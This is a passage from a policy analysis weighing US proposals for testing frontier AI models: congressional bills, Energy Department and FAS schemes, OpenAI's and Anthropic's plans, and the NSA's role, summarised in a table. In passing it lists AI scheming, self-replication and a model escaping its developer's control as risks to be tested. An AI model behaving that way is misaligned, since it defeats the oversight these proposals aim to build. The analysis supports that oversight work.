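Government testing would need a much larger budget. The House bill would put the Commerce centre into law, raise its funding to $20 million a year and cap the number of technical experts it could hire under special rules. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, withdrew an amendment for $100 million because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If the centre split its whole budget evenly among five American developers, it would have $4 million for each under the bill or $20 million under the amendment, with nothing left for Chinese models.

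The House Science Committee approved that bill unanimously in June. But none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Private auditors may get the work before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If developers comply, Congress will be deciding how to regulate an existing market, and auditors will depend on developers for business before any regulator oversees them.

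### An evaluation programme in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Captain Compliance's *Congress’s AI Evaluation Act*. Developers could not deploy such a model unless they met the programme's requirements, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rule. Some of the tests would be classified (ObjectSecurity).

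The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The bill's text on congress.wiki requires the plan to analyse test results on weapons, self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and to recommend standards and licensing rules based on those results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, partly because the bill takes superintelligence seriously enough to consider nationalisation.

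This bill would restore a legal duty to test for nuclear risks, which the department lost when Trump replaced NSM-25. It would also let the laboratories' specialists test models without waiting for a developer's invitation. The main difficulty is that the laboratories increasingly rely on the same developers for their own research. The laboratories are also slow, because a good biology study takes months, and a developer could not deploy its model in the meantime. The department could reply that quick automated tests would be enough for most models, and that only those that looked dangerous would need long studies.

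A computing threshold is easy to check but doesn't measure danger. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, and a small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger chatbot. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious frontier AI bills.

### Outside assessors for the NSA, or a new laboratory

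The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a smaller change that would leave the NSA's review in place. The Pentagon would appoint outside assessors to check how the NSA sets and applies its standard for covered models. The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run for the government under long-term agreements. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

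These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to government approval of cloud computing services, which outside assessors examine before officials authorise them.

It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. A hospital that was left out could then see why, and officials would find it harder to reward friends.

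But the assessors, though independent of the developers, would not be independent of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. Their work would also take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days. Their ties to the Pentagon would matter less if they had to put disagreements in writing, because inspectors or members of Congress with clearances could then read them. The Pentagon could appoint assessors without a new law, although nothing public suggests that it has.

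The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre of the same type for the Commerce Department. The new centre would develop evaluation methods, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. The existing Commerce centre would supervise it.

The proposal is mainly about hiring. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A research centre doesn't have to follow federal hiring rules. The Federation gives two possible sizes:

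- a prototype with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year
- a full laboratory, for which it offers the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year

The institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which also has to cover computers and buildings, so a laboratory on that budget couldn't match industry pay either. The Federation expects some researchers to accept less in return for interesting problems and the freedom to publish. Scientists who left industry because they couldn't publish may accept those terms, but the White House would have to let them publish. The Commerce centre's staff, who already work on such problems, have had to stop publishing.

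A new centre would also take about 18 months to set up and might hire away the Commerce centre's few experts. The Federation wants the two to exchange staff regularly, but this would help only if both had enough people. The proposed laboratory would have no power to make developers hand over models.

### What the developers want

OpenAI's June plan would make the Commerce centre test the most capable models before public release but give it no power to block them. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, relies on private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

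The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

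Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a tester might show that a model can help make a virus without being able to show that anyone is about to use it. Anthropic, which recently faced a sudden government restriction, can fairly say that a clear standard protects companies from arbitrary orders. But Congress could provide that protection by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal, without setting the bar so high. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

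Both companies prefer a civilian body that outsiders can deal with openly, which would also benefit the public. They disagree on whether the government should run the tests itself. OpenAI's plan is stronger on this point because the Commerce centre would not lose income by reporting a serious problem.

### The case for leaving the lead with the NSA

The NSA already has a classified hacking benchmark, secure computers and models to test. If a bill with an 18-month delay became law in January 2027, it would not fully apply until July 2028, and a new laboratory might take about as long to set up. Moving the hacking tests to a civilian body before it was ready would leave the government with weaker tests for the most immediate danger.

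This is a good argument for continuing the NSA's tests during any change, but it doesn't show that the agency should make the final decision in the long term. NSA specialists could support a civilian review instead, as GCHQ supports UK AISI. The agency's defenders could reply that a civilian office will always understand secret findings less well than the people who produced them. That is a real disadvantage, but staff with clearances can reduce it.

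### Which gaps each design would close

The table applies the five possible gaps to each design. Ratings for the bills are provisional because their sponsors may change the texts.

| Design | Compares American and foreign AI | Covers dangers beyond hacking | Reaches unreleased models | Gets results to those who need them | Keeps testing apart from spying | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
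| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Verifiers depend on their clients |
| MONITOR Act | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Slow or political licensing |
| SAFE AI Act | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Evaluators grow too close to companies |
| Energy Department programme | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Testers rely on developers for research |
| Outside assessors for the NSA | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Less time for each review |
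| National AI laboratory | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Competition for scarce experts |
| OpenAI's plan | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Missed deadlines let models through |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | High bar for blocking a model |
| NSA keeps the lead | Possibly, in secret | No | No | No | No | None, but the current risks remain |

No design fully separates testing from spying, because none is known to stop the NSA from running its own review. A civilian tester would at least know about the flaws it found itself.

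The comparison of American and foreign AI gets the least attention, although this gap is the one most closely connected to the separation of foreign intelligence from domestic testing. The bills regulate developers under American jurisdiction, and an American law can't make a company in Beijing hand over an unreleased model. The proposed national laboratory comes closest to filling this gap, since it would test foreign models and assess international competition, but it would still need intelligence on what Chinese companies had not released. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft had the Commerce centre work with intelligence agencies as well as the Energy and Defense Departments. A sponsor could build on that by requiring an annual joint classified comparison with a public summary.

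Most of these reforms would also leave gaps in how results are shared. If SAFE's evaluators found that an American model could attack power stations, the bill would let the commerce secretary block the model, but grid operators would also need to know what to repair, and the NSA would need to know whether foreign hackers were using the same method. Sponsors could add a deadline for passing on such findings, with an exception for secrecy that the sender would have to justify in writing. Biden's 30-day rule also had an exception for secrecy, but it didn't require a justification.
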